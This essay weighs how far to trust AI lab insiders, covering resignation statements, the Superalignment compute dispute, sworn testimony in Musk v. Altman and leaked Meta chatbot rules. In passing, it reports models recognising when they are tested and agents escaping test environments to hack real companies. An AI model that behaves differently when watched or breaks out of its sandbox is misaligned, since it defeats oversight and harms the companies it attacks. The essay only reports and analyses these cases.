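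Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he left, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) cites two shorter estimates, a report that he joined only in July and critics' figure of six weeks. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* says he started at OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including the model GPT-4o. He is therefore a better witness to OpenAI than to Anthropic, although most of the headlines were about Anthropic.

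Anthropic is preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving two months early probably cost him a lot of money, which is good evidence that he was sincere. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. But he still owns shares in OpenAI. His statement worked against his own interest if warnings about AI frighten investors, but it may have helped him if they impress investors with the power of the technology. Outsiders don't know which effect is larger, so they can't tell whether his shares gave him a reason to speak or to stay quiet.

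In interviews, he separated what he saw from what he fears. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarizes his interview with WIRED, in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not believe it was currently cutting corners. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm would have left these statements out, so they are credible as a report of what he saw. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic as a whole, because a newcomer who trains models may never attend the meetings where executives weigh a safety test against a launch date.

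These concessions seem to contradict Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly. The two are compatible if the charge is a moral judgement about the whole enterprise, that building such systems in a race is irresponsible however carefully each company works.

He also reported observing at work that models now recognize when someone is testing them, and that colleagues spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Test records could confirm the first observation, and other employees could confirm the second. He also predicts that companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. Three years inside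 two labs gave him some basis for judging how fast models improve, but neither he nor anyone else could have observed the future loss of control he describes.

### What current employees confirmed

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, though employees usually stay silent when a colleague resigns in protest. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and estimated the probability of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to have such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Lichtenberg (2026) reports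 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, also a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are strong evidence for one of Coxon's claims, that some of the people building AI believe it could cause human extinction. Hubinger can report his own beliefs first-hand. Marks' remark about senior staff is a generalization from conversations, but Marks was in a position to have them. The three posted their replies days before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. They therefore took some risk, though probably a small one, because the company's leaders had often given similar warnings.

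Coxon and Hubinger agreed on less than it seemed. If Anthropic is trying its best, as Hubinger thinks, then calling it irresponsible is at least debatable. Coxon also wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, while Hubinger wrote about the next ten years.

The agreement also adds little support to the forecast. Three safety researchers at one company have read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so their estimates are not independent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers give far lower ones. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Most of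 these researchers did not work at frontier labs. A number like Hubinger's can therefore come from public arguments alone, and it isn't a sign that he has seen something alarming that outsiders haven't.

### The critics

Several journalists complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found the posts vague and lacking in proof or examples that regulators could act on. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no non-public information about their practices. Krietzberg is mostly right. The closest Coxon came to a disclosure was saying that executives are more frightened in private than in public, and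 he named none of them.

Others suspected a campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, according to paddo, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon told WIRED that he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency organization, and fame would help with either. Advance planning shows that he wanted an audience, but an honest person with an urgent warning would also want one, so it has little bearing on whether his claims are accurate.

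A more serious charge is that such warnings serve the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that protects established firms. This explanation fits Coxon badly, because he had no Anthropic shares, urged other researchers to reconsider their work, and wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, which would hurt both companies. It fits his colleagues somewhat better, since they presumably own shares, but they would be unlikely to promote the company's future products by admitting that it has no plan for controlling them.

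Critics also disagree about whether the warnings help Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei in October to complain about "panic-inducing commentary" before the share listing. Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He was assuming that the warnings ought to put investors off.

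In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the employees' judgement but not their sincerity. He suspects that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence has heavily influenced the leaders of these companies and many of their staff. If people join Anthropic because they already fear AI, they would express fear whatever they saw there, so their fear would be almost no evidence of danger. This is a good reason not to treat lab employees' beliefs as evidence in themselves.

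Doubts about former employees' motives don't disprove the events they cite. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and hacked real companies. Newport accepts that these attacks happened but attributes them to a narrow class of agents, which developers had equipped with hacking tools and left running for days without supervision. The two disagree about what the incidents imply for future systems, and readers can follow that argument without deciding whose motives are better.

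### View counts and specific complaints

Lichtenberg compares the audiences of three resignations from AI labs. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, Jan Leike's posts about OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and the letter in which Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, but that does not show that he was more credible, and he had far less responsibility for safety than Leike or Sharma.

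One possible reason for the difference is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon attributed the response mainly to timing, because AI models had recently escaped from test environments. The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are evidence because these three had knowledge of their own, unlike most of the millions of people who viewed or shared the post.

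Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team for about a year and had been at the company since 2023, so he had much more time than Coxon to observe its culture. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he gave no example of a decision that went wrong. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and observes that departing researchers sometimes use such statements to exonerate themselves or to advertise a new company. Sharma had no obvious commercial motive, as he was thinking of taking a degree in poetry. His letter is probably sincere, but what it describes could happen at almost any workplace where people have ideals and work to deadlines.

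Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, was more specific. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and, in resignation posts that Fortune (2024) reported, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for quite some time. Those statements are judgements, but he also said that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power) and that this had made its research harder and harder. That claim could be checked against company records and with other members of the team.

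A sceptic could also question Leike's motives, because less than two weeks after his posts he announced that he was joining Anthropic to do similar work.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI broke up the team, about 25 people, within days of Sutskever and Leike leaving in May 2024.

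In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) investigated Leike's complaint using accounts from half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said that the team never received close to 20% of the company's computing power. It got a much smaller allocation in the quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five sources supported Leike's account and said that the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence in the failed attempt to remove Altman. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

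The disagreement about when the shortage began affects the explanation for it more than the complaint itself. If the shortage began after Altman's return, it could have resulted from the power struggle. If it existed from the start, OpenAI had probably never given the promise much priority. Leike said only that things had been difficult "over the past few months", which fits either explanation.

The six sources amount to fewer than six independent confirmations, because in a team of about 25, most people would have learned of the refusals from the same few managers. Leike may also have been one of the sources. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares. OpenAI, which held the allocation records, did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

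In 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, it found that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Whether that broke the promise depends on how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, which one of Kahn's sources said it never told the team. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

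The team existed for about ten months, so at an even 5% a year it should have received about 4%, two to four times the reported 1% or 2%. On the most lenient reading, the reported share was on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team long before the larger share was due. OpenAI could still have given the rest to safety researchers elsewhere in the company. The reporting does establish that Leike's team had little computing power and that executives turned down its requests for more. His complaint about computing power was therefore accurate, whatever part his next job played in his decision to speak.

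### Interests that point both ways

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI was betraying its nonprofit mission. In the declaration filed with the brief, Todor Markov, one of the twelve, accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements and called him "a person of low integrity". He described OpenAI's charter, its public commitment to safety and broad benefit, as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

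Markov's job at Anthropic gave him a reason to discredit a competitor. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Any Anthropic shares he held would have given him the opposite incentive. Outsiders don't know how much he had in each company, and knowing his incentives would not show whether Altman lied.

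Markov's declaration is easier to assess one claim at a time. Other employees who heard Altman could confirm or contradict Markov's account of what Altman told the staff, and the exit documents in Vox already cast some doubt on Altman's denial. Markov also claims that the charter had been a facade all along, which is an inference about the intentions of several people over many years. Resentment at having believed in the charter could easily influence that inference, even in someone who reports conversations accurately.

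OpenAI said, in a statement that Goldman quotes, that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic. A job there can't explain why the rest joined the brief. But most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, and they may have shared a conviction about how OpenAI ought to behave. They also endorsed a single text, which makes the brief weaker evidence than twelve separate accounts would be.

Another of the twelve, Daniel Kokotajlo, joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He told the *New York Times* that when he refused to sign the exit agreement, his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his net worth. He expected to lose that money by refusing, though he may have lost nothing in the end because OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel shares. If he kept the shares, he later had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. He also had a professional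 stake in his warnings as the leader of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress.

Some people leave on good terms and say so. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, published an essay called *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, a few weeks after leaving. He wrote that he hadn't left because of any personal drama, and he praised the company's energy and ambition. He believed more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on theoretical ones such as an AI that seeks power.

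French-Owen had reasons to be kind to OpenAI, including friends at the company and perhaps shares in it. He had also spent his year there building products, so he was less likely than Leike to see a safety team lose an argument about resources. Still, the two accounts are compatible. French-Owen arrived in May 2024, the month OpenAI broke up the team that worked on controlling superintelligent systems. He describes many people working on the harms of current products and fewer on future dangers, which is roughly what an observer would expect to find after the breakup.

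### Whether a motive makes a claim less accurate

Research on fraud cases suggests that a selfish motive does not always make accusations worse. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the US False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Critics of such rewards expect them to attract baseless claims. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals court rulings made the rewards more attractive in some parts of the country but not others, so the economists could compare lawsuits in the two groups.

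The number of lawsuits increased by 6.9% where the incentives rose. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, and the share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. This suggests that greed did not mainly attract baseless claims, because the government should have dismissed more of those quickly. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have reported the problem inside the company first. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd's survey of the wider research, also calls the evidence on reward programs "rather encouraging".

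These results do not mean that most accusations are true. In an earlier version of the study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement, and they saw this as a reason to worry about meritless claims. Settlements are also an imperfect measure of whether an accusation is true, since some innocent companies pay to end a lawsuit and some guilty ones win.

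The findings are even harder to apply to AI labs, because a False Claims Act whistleblower gets paid only if the case succeeds. That gives even a greedy whistleblower a reason to bring claims that will survive an investigation. A researcher who has moved to a rival or is building a career as a commentator gains from criticizing the old employer whether or not the criticism is accurate, at least until someone disproves it. The study supports the limited conclusion that a financial motive need not lower the quality of claims when the reward depends on being right.

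### When motive should lower belief

The effect of a motive depends on what other evidence is available. A former employee with nothing to gain might make a certain accusation with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, and a reader who was 50% sure of the accusation before hearing it should be 91% sure afterward. If the former employee had a job at a competitor, the two probabilities might rise to 0.4 and 0.2. The ratio would fall to 2, and the same reader should be only 67% sure.

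Suppose a reporter then obtains an internal document that is 20 times as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. The reader becomes 99.5% sure in the first case and 97.6% sure in the second, so the difference made by the speaker's motive shrinks from 24 percentage points to two. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the additional evidence is strong and does not come from the speaker.

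Motive should therefore count most against an accusation that rests on one person's word, particularly if it concerns someone's character or intentions. For example, a reader who knows only that Markov worked for a competitor should heavily discount his description of the charter as a facade. His shares in OpenAI are a reason to discount it less, but they don't corroborate it as a second witness would. Sharma had little to gain from his letter, but even a reader who trusts him completely doesn't learn from it what Anthropic did.

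Once other people and internal documents had supported Leike's complaint about computing power, readers needed little trust in him to believe it. Coxon's claim that his colleagues are afraid also came to depend less on his word when some of them confirmed it under their own names. But his motives, whether selfish or noble, can neither refute nor support his forecast, which depends on evidence about AI systems and on arguments about how they will develop.

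## Testimony under oath and court records

Someone who publishes a resignation statement decides what goes into it and can ignore questions about it. Witnesses in a lawsuit lose much of that control. In the United States, anyone who deliberately lies under oath about something material to a case commits perjury, a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The other side's lawyers can cross-examine witnesses, looking for gaps and contradictions. Before trial, during discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from its opponent and from outsiders, and can question people in depositions, which are sworn interviews outside the courtroom.

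Several OpenAI insiders testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and given it about $38 million. He claimed that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. OpenAI countered that Musk had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

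### Sworn answers and private messages

The threat of a perjury charge matters most for facts that records could disprove. A witness who denies sending an email risks the other side producing a copy. The threat has much less effect on judgements, because hardly anyone could prove that a witness doesn't believe a company's culture is toxic. When Altman defended himself on the stand as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), the oath did almost nothing to make that description more credible.

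Saying "I don't remember" is also a fairly safe answer for a witness under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist says it repeatedly. That may well have been true, since the events were two years old.

Cross-examination works best when the lawyer can compare testimony with a written record. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describe how Sarah Eddy, an OpenAI lawyer, questioned former board member Shivon Zilis and kept returning to the transcript of Zilis's deposition to point out where Eddy thought the courtroom answers differed from it. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony.

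Many of these documents became public only because of the lawsuit. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reviews thousands of pages that the court unsealed in January 2026, including a line from Brockman's diary, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Asked about it in his deposition, Brockman said that money had been secondary to the mission. The diary is stronger evidence that he was thinking about a fortune than his answer is of how he ranked it against the mission, because he wrote the diary for himself and gave the answer as a defendant.

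Documents can also reveal information that a witness withholds. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever what his OpenAI shares had been worth when the board fired Altman. Sutskever's own lawyer told him not to give a figure, and he didn't. But in a text exchange that Heath describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. The difference puts the estimated value of his vested shares at about $4 billion.

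Even private documents are written for particular readers. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo against Altman for three directors, who had asked him for screenshots. He testified that he had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence", so the memo is closer to an argument than to a neutral record. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and lawyers can obtain such a message in discovery only if someone has kept a copy.

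### What the lawyers and the judge left out

Lawyers call witnesses who help their side and ask questions they expect to produce favorable answers. They may also rehearse testimony with a witness, provided they don't encourage lying, so a witness may sound confident partly because of practice. Jurors saw only segments of some depositions. An exhibit catalogue hosted on Hugging Face lists a text thread between Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as an exhibit for both sides. Few messages about a lab's safety practices are likely to interest either side that much unless they bear on the legal claim.

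According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, narrowed the subject further by telling both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. The court admitted evidence about safety reviews because it bore on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission and whether Altman had been honest with the board. Nobody was trying to establish how well OpenAI tested its models overall.

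Rules of evidence exclude some material that an ordinary reader would want to see. In a pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) excluded press releases as hearsay. It also excluded OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, partly because nobody from that office would be there to be cross-examined. Chance also affects which evidence is admitted. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document, which opened the way to wide-ranging evidence about his attempt to buy OpenAI's assets.

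A lawyer's question is not evidence, although it can sound like it in a news report. After Altman's cross-examination, his lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Expert testimony can mislead in a similar way when it answers a hypothetical question. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, to assume that a chief executive had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept this, but he had no first-hand knowledge of any safety review at OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000.

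### Rosie Campbell on the safety teams

Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called on 7 May, had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI. She had worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and how to reduce them. Campbell testified that while she was there, the company became less focused on research and more on products. It eliminated her team and the Superalignment team. OpenAI offered members of her team the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her continue her work, and she left. About half of the team also left, according to a Business Insider report that Sarkari Forms reposted.

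OpenAI's own records could confirm the breakup of the teams. Its meaning is less certain, because a company can close a specialized team and spread the work among other departments. Campbell believed OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. She had chosen this work as her career, so she was well qualified to judge its importance but also likely to rate it highly.

On cross-examination, a defense lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that developing commercial AI did, but said such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The deals may have served OpenAI's mission if the company can only make AI safe by building the most advanced models itself, but that defense is weaker if useful safety research needs far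 less computing power.

She also explained why she had signed the employees' letter of November 2023 demanding Altman's return. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes Business Insider's report of her testimony, in which she said she had seen his return as the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her answer confirms that at least one person signed the nearly unanimous letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman's approach to safety. It also weakens any suggestion that she had approved of Altman then and changed her mind after losing her team.

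Campbell, a witness for Musk, conceded that his company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had little reason to say this, so it is good evidence that she was not simply repeating his side's case. It is much weaker evidence about xAI, because her experience was at OpenAI. OpenAI's safety practices could also be inadequate even if they were better than xAI's.

Most people know this testimony only through reporters, who can compress it or get it wrong. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams, but the company had already broken up the Superalignment team that May. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California streamed audio of the trial from 4 May, but its notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), prohibited recording. Readers need the official transcript to check whether the error was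 Campbell's or the reporter's.

### What the board heard about GPT-4

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, testified in a video deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She mentioned three incidents, easily conflated in news reports, involving the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release.

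| Incident | Sworn source | What the witness could know directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reached users in India before the safety board had reviewed it | McCauley | Whether Altman had told the directors |
| Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | McCauley | What Altman told the directors |
| Altman said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need a review | Murati | What Altman told her |

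The India claim was public well before the trial, as the basis of a complaint about Microsoft's Bing that Daniel Kokotajlo made to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied the complaint. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run a small test in India with an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Microsoft's admission is much stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's account, because it was against the company's interest and he had only reported what colleagues believed, though neither statement was made under oath.

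In the part of her deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer asked McCauley whether one of the incidents behind Altman's dismissal was his failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone out in India without the safety board's review. She answered, "Yes." Her testimony added sworn confirmation from a named director who knew from her own experience what Altman had told the board. It added little about the test itself, because the lawyer described the incident, the question assumed that the review hadn't happened, and McCauley presumably learned about the test from someone else.

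The release and the silence about it are also evidence of different things. Microsoft's test went ahead without a review, so the safety procedure did not reliably bind OpenAI's most important partner. If Altman knew and said nothing, the directors could not properly oversee him. He may not have known at first, in which case the release would reflect badly on the procedure but less on his honesty. Messages showing when he learned of the test would be the most useful documents, but McCauley mentioned none in her one-word answer.

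There was more written evidence about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots showing that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's advice. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified in her own video deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Sutskever had made the same accusation in his memo.

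Cross-examination showed that the three accounts rest almost entirely on one witness, Murati. Sutskever admitted that all his screenshots on the matter came from her and that he had not discussed it with Jason Kwon, the executive whose advice was in question. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. "I knew it through secondhand knowledge," he said. McCauley's screenshots were probably the ones in his memo, since she was among the directors who received it. The claim about what Altman told Murati is still well supported, because she was there and the messages date from the time. Her testimony doesn't show that OpenAI released the model without a review.

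Sworn testimony did more to corroborate a complaint about how the board learned of ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, another former director, said on a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." At the trial she testified that the board often learned of major developments that way, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, and McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman had not told the board before ChatGPT's release. Both women knew firsthand what they had been told, so their testimony is good evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed. It is not good evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe, and Toner said the product's safety had not been the directors' main worry.

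### The verdict

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A deadline for suing depends on when the plaintiff knew or should have known about the alleged wrong, so the jury could reach this verdict without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

OpenAI's lawyers read more into the verdict. They told The American Lawyer (2026) that they had used the same evidence to show that Musk's claims were both too late and without merit. The evidence was that he knew early on that the mission would need billions of dollars. "The jury agreed," they said. Even if they are right about what persuaded the jurors, the argument was about money and corporate structure, so jurors could accept it and still believe everything Campbell and McCauley said about safety.

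The jury's finding was about a deadline, so the verdict is almost no evidence about OpenAI's safety culture in either direction. A victory for Musk would not have been much better evidence, since a jury could have found that OpenAI broke its promises about profit and still thought its models were well tested. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge told the court the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", but the verdict doesn't show whom they believed about the safety board.

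### Testimony to Congress

Lab insiders also testify to congressional committees, sometimes under oath, and lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. But no opposing lawyer cross-examines these witnesses. Each member of Congress has a few minutes for questions, often uses the time to make a speech, and rarely has the company's internal messages at hand.

Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and said he was paid only enough for health insurance. Senator John Kennedy responded to the remark about pay with "You need a lawyer" and did not ask about indirect holdings. Three years later, questioned by Molo at trial, Altman acknowledged an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to iWired News' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026). His Senate answer may have been accurate if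 he meant shares in his own name, and a follow-up question could have clarified this at the hearing.

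## Leaked documents and why employees leak

Employees who leak confidential information choose what to release and to whom, unlike witnesses at a trial or hearing, who speak because someone called them and answer the questions they are asked. Leakers usually stay anonymous, and many keep working at the company. Some only talk to a reporter, but others hand over documents, which outsiders can examine without having to trust the person who supplied them.

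### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Voice includes complaining to a manager, appealing to someone higher up and trying to mobilize public opinion. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its best critics.

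An employee who leaves an AI lab can lose unvested shares, and one who criticizes it openly can lose a promotion or the job itself. An employee who leaks keeps the salary, the shares and the access to information as long as nobody finds out. Leaking is therefore a way to object for people who find open dissent too risky or have already tried it without success. Most of the insiders in AIWI's published named cases first raised their concerns internally, and in most cases someone took the concerns to regulators or legislators after that failed. There are only six such cases, some from companies that are not frontier labs, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

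Someone who joined a lab for its mission may leak out of loyalty to that mission if they believe the executives have abandoned it.

But protest is only one reason to leak. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a law article about US government secrecy, Pozen (2013) repeats Stephen Hess's 1984 list of motives. Officials leak to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or block a policy, to settle a grudge, to test the public's reaction to a plan, or to expose an abuse. Hess guessed that vanity was the most common motive, while former officials and academics put more weight on policy. Pozen concludes that the vast majority of people who leak classified information have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. The proportions may differ at AI labs, but a leak is weak evidence of discontent until its content is known.

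### Leaks, plants and the cases between them

Leaders also release confidential information themselves. A plant is a disclosure that leaders have approved and made to look like a leak. It lets a government or a company test reactions to an idea or present its side of a dispute without having to answer for it officially.

Pozen argues that most anonymous disclosures in Washington fall somewhere between leaks and plants, and calls these mixed cases "pleaks". For example, a senior official may have general permission to discuss a subject with reporters but no specific permission to disclose a particular fact. Pozen places disclosures on this spectrum by how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure serves the president's wishes, and how likely the president would be to approve of that kind of person releasing it that way. The same scheme works for a company if the chief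 executive takes the president's place. Suppose a head of product tells a reporter about an unreleased model to build excitement. Nobody approved the conversation, but the chief executive may be happy with the coverage.

Who gains from a story is one clue to whether it was leaked or planted. A story that embarrasses the whole leadership is unlikely to be a plant, though one that embarrasses a single executive may come from a rival inside the company. Timing can also be suspicious, if a flattering disclosure appears just before a share sale or a competitor's launch.

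A leak of a few well-chosen sentences from a memo is more likely to be a plant than a leak of the entire memo. Pozen explains that senior officials rarely need to hand over documents, because journalists already find their word credible and newsworthy. He expects whole files to come mostly from lower-ranking people who are further from the organization's way of thinking.

The last clue is whether the organization looks for the source. Sagar (2013), in a reply to Pozen, explains that if a government punished only genuine leaks, observers could work out that the disclosures it left alone were plants. An investigation is therefore some evidence that leadership did not want the disclosure. The lack of a known investigation is hardly evidence of a plant, since organizations ignore most leaks and a company can investigate without telling anyone. Pozen estimates that the US government historically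 indicted people in fewer than 0.3% of the leak cases that officials had referred to prosecutors or otherwise documented.

Leading national security journalists told Pozen that they often couldn't tell what level of authorization a source had. One article can also contain both authorized and unauthorized disclosures, because a reporter who has obtained a leak will often take it to the leadership, which then supplies its own confidential details to limit the damage.

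### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Readers of a leaked document should check whether it is authentic, whether it is a draft or a policy in force, who wrote it and for whom, and what text surrounds the passage that made the news. Meta's 200-page chatbot policy, which Reuters revealed in August 2025 and Meta confirmed as genuine, does well on most of these checks.

The document was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", according to the Reuters story, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It defined which chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter, told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that it was an operational document Meta was using to train the model, not a loose collection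 of ideas.

The document stated that the permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set a minimum standard and didn't instruct chatbots to flirt with children. A reader who saw only the headline could miss that. But the rules that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children also forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and they included worked examples, one about an eight-year-old, which shows that whoever wrote them had thought about where to draw the line.

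This makes Meta's explanation harder to accept. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and Horwitz understood Meta to mean that senior policy staff had never intended to authorize them. But the document listed approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist. Both can be true if the people who approved the 200 pages did not read every example. In that case, they reviewed the rules carelessly rather than deliberately accepting the risk, but careless review of rules about children is still worrying.

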